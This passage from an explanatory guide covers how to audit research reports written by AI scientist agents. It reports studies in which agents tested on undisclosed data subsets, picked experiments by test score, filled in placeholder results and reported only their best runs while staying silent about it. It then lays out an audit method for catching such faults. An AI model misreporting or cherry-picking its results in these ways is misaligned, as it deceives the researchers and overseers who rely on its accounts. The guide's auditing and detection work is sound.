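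The AI Scientist v2 exceeded that ceiling in five of 20 runs, four times with a score above 97%. In all five, it had tested on a subset of the data or on data it had generated itself, although the researchers had supplied a script for loading the full dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and its papers disclosed neither case. The AI Scientist's papers also sometimes failed to mention this. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data, a less severe conclusion than the one in Kasirzadeh's *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*.

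The researchers also examined how the systems choose which experiment to report. They took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. Then they reversed the test scores, left everything else alone and asked each system to choose again:

| System | Test scores | Chose the best candidate on training and validation | Chose the worst |
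|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. A system that chooses by test score will tend to report whichever experiment was luckiest on the test set.

Both systems ran on models that are now old. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes a cruder fault in such systems. When their code failed, agents generated placeholder data and reported the results as if the analysis had worked. In Lee and colleagues' tests of newer agents, only two of 135 papers contained typed-in results, both from open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra's papers never contradicted its code or its recorded numbers.

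Selective reporting has lasted longer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that method's gain. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary of the test, agents made many nearly identical runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they knew about it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that went beyond what the task called for.

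### Reading the paper or running the code

Luo and colleagues tested whether an automated auditor could catch four defects: unsuitable benchmarks, leakage, misused metrics and selective reporting. For each defect they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The researchers had planted some of the defects by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

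The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for leakage, from 45.5% to 80%. For selective reporting, the share of cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%. A current model would probably do better with the same files, but no model can find a run from the paper alone if the paper doesn't mention it.

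A November 2026 study on the preprint site alphaXiv gives a more favourable picture of agents. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, lists it as the work of Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. In Maier's account, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims, 32 times in total. Nobody knows how many of the other 42 had errors to correct, so these figures don't give a detection rate, but they do show that agents will retract a claim without a person telling them to.

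The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. When other agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. This is a much better result than in *Into the Unknown*, and the ledger is a likely reason. Incentives may also have helped, since negative results earned the same credit as positive ones and only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

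Agent reviewers did much worse when they had only text. The agents' journal sent its referees 16 flawed drafts and 16 corrected versions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones, apparently because the corrections disclosed the weakness.

| What the reviewer had | Flawed work caught | Sound work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
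| Paper only (Luo and colleagues) | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code (Luo and colleagues) | 78% | 30% |
| Text only (alphaXiv study) | 11 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Maier gives no comparable figures for reviewers who ran the code, but a related test shows what running it adds. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The scripts overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. Readers could not have told which major criticisms would do so from the referees' text alone. Text-only reviews are attractive because they are cheap. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, or less than four cents each.

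The study's best-known result deserves some doubt for the same reason. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. That comparison relied on ratings by two models that read only the text. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 text-only judges tested failed a simple check that used papers with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

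An audit has to check a report's claims as well as its numbers, because people and models can draw wrong conclusions from accurate numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant difference as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

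### An audit in four steps

The auditor needs the report, the original plan, the code, the output files and the execution record. The work starts with the numbers.

**Trace each number to an output file.** The auditor should identify the run, metric and seed behind each number, because finding the value somewhere proves little. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, a search for the value alone accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper, C, with the words that label the entry in the file, E:

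score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

The numerator counts shared words, and the denominator lowers the score of long labels that overlap with many phrases. If the words in the paper are "mean validation loss decay" and the label is "mean validation loss", the score is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75. The label "step time" would score 0. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number. It certifies the original number only if that number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every altered version.

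Annotators agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. The checker also missed many traceable numbers, including 19 of the 31 it did not certify in the papers held back for the final test. A failed check is therefore a reason to look more closely at a number, but it is not evidence of misconduct. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised far more of the traceable numbers from the same evidence, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among numbers not used in tuning, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable.

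If a report has too many numbers to trace, the auditor should check the main ones and a random sample of the rest. Checking only the headline numbers can make a report look more accurate than it is. Claude Opus 5.5's papers did well with the original grader, which examined a few numbers in each, but the checker could certify only 14% of their numbers, compared with 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 30 randomly chosen numbers are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the numbers in the report are wrong. A script that copies results from the output files into the report would prevent most labelling errors.

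**Count the runs launched against the runs reported.** The list of launches should come from the execution record or the cluster's job scheduler, since an agent's own completion check may leave out the same runs as its launch script. For the weight-decay report, the count might look like this:

| Experiment | Planned | Launched | Finished | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.05, original data | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
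| Weight decay 0.05, second dataset | 3 | 0 | 0 | "also holds" |

If fewer runs were launched than planned, some of the work never took place, and if fewer were reported than launched, some results were omitted. An omission can be legitimate, for example when a machine lost power, but the rule for excluding runs should apply equally to the baseline and should not depend on the score. Counting test examples as well as runs would catch the undisclosed subsets that Luo and colleagues found.

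**The auditor can match each causal claim to a test** by searching the report for words such as "because", "due to" and "comes from", then asking which run would have turned out differently if the explanation were false. If there is no such run, the agent should label the cause as a guess. To test the claim about rare words, the agent could score the saved models separately on rare and common words, without any new training. If the whole gain came from common words, the explanation would be wrong. If it came from rare words, the agent could report where the gain occurred, but still not why weaker decay produced it.

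The auditor should also check descriptions of the method against the code, because *Into the Unknown* found that mismatches between the two were the most common defect. In one case, a paper described a model term that the final simulation never applied. For each component that the report credits, the auditor should find the line of code that implements it and check that the reported run executed that line.

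A second model should rerun the main result, preferably one from a different developer, since Maier notes that agents built on the same models shared blind spots. The auditor should ask it to recompute the number, not to give an opinion on whether the report is accurate. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check agents' claims against their logs, it accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a human coder accepted only 36.

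The second model can first recalculate the average from the saved losses, which takes seconds and would reveal the missing sixth run. It can then retrain the baseline and the variant from a clean copy of the code, once with a reported seed and once with a new one. The reported seed should give almost the same losses as before, and the new seed should give a difference within the range expected from the noise floor.

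In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) builds this check into an automated research system. A reviewer from another model family reruns each study from its records before the first agent revises the paper. All five reported runs ended with a revised paper whose results others can recompute.

After such an audit, the weight-decay report might read: "We launched seven runs with a weight decay of 0.05. One diverged, and the other six averaged a loss of 3.2765, compared with 3.280 for the baseline. We did not test why the loss fell, and we did not train on the second dataset."
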